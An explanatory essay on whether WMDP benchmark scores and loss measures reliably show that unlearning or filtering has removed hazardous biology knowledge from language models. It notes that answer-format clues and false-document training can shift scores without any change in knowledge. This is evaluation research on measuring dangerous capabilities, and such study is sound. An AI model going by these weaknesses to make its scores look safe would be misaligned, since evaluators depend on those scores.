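Li and colleagues regard WMDP as more informative when scores are low, because a low-scoring model probably lacks knowledge needed for misuse, while a high-scoring one might still be unable to combine its knowledge into a workable plan. To support the claim about low scores, they tested models on 122 biology questions that they had kept private as too sensitive. The models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the public questions can stand in for more sensitive ones, but only for knowledge that a multiple-choice question can test.

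The scores can mislead even about factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model that had lost every relevant fact could still score well above the 25% expected from random guessing. Zephyr scored 29.3% after unlearning, far below 46%, which suggests that CUT disrupted how the model handled such questions as well as reducing its knowledge.

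To limit this problem, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also tested their models on 1,076 questions without showing the options. Filtering did best on these, but a competing method that scrambles the model's activations on harmful text did better when the options were shown. The question format can therefore determine which method looks more successful.

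One of their failed experiments gives even more reason to doubt the benchmark. The researchers trained models on deliberately false documents about dangerous biology, hoping to suppress the real knowledge, but the models' WMDP scores often went up. If the documents were false as intended, they should not have taught the models true facts, so the researchers suspect that the training made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. At least some of a WMDP score can apparently change without any change in useful knowledge.

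Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so it avoids the clues in multiple-choice questions. However, a few very badly predicted words can raise the average while most of the knowledge remains. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) checks for this after removing biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, and finds that predictions became worse across biology text. It also measures loss on related subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, separately from history and culture. This is a better check for side effects than a single general score, although predicting an encyclopedia article is very different from helping someone in a laboratory.

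The second part of the UVA project therefore depends on the question behind the first, which is whether benchmark scores predict practical ability. Researchers mainly use benchmarks to judge whether a model has lost risky knowledge and kept useful knowledge. If the scores predict practical ability poorly, a model could fail WMDP and still give someone much the same practical help as before. It could also keep its MMLU biology score but become worse at finding the fault in a student's protocol.

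Laboratory results could help show whether a model is still useful after risky knowledge is removed, if the students work with both the changed model and an ordinary one, but the team has not announced plans to do this. The results could do much less to show that the risky knowledge is gone, because all the experiments will use harmless organisms. To check that, the researchers will still need a substitute test they have reason to trust.
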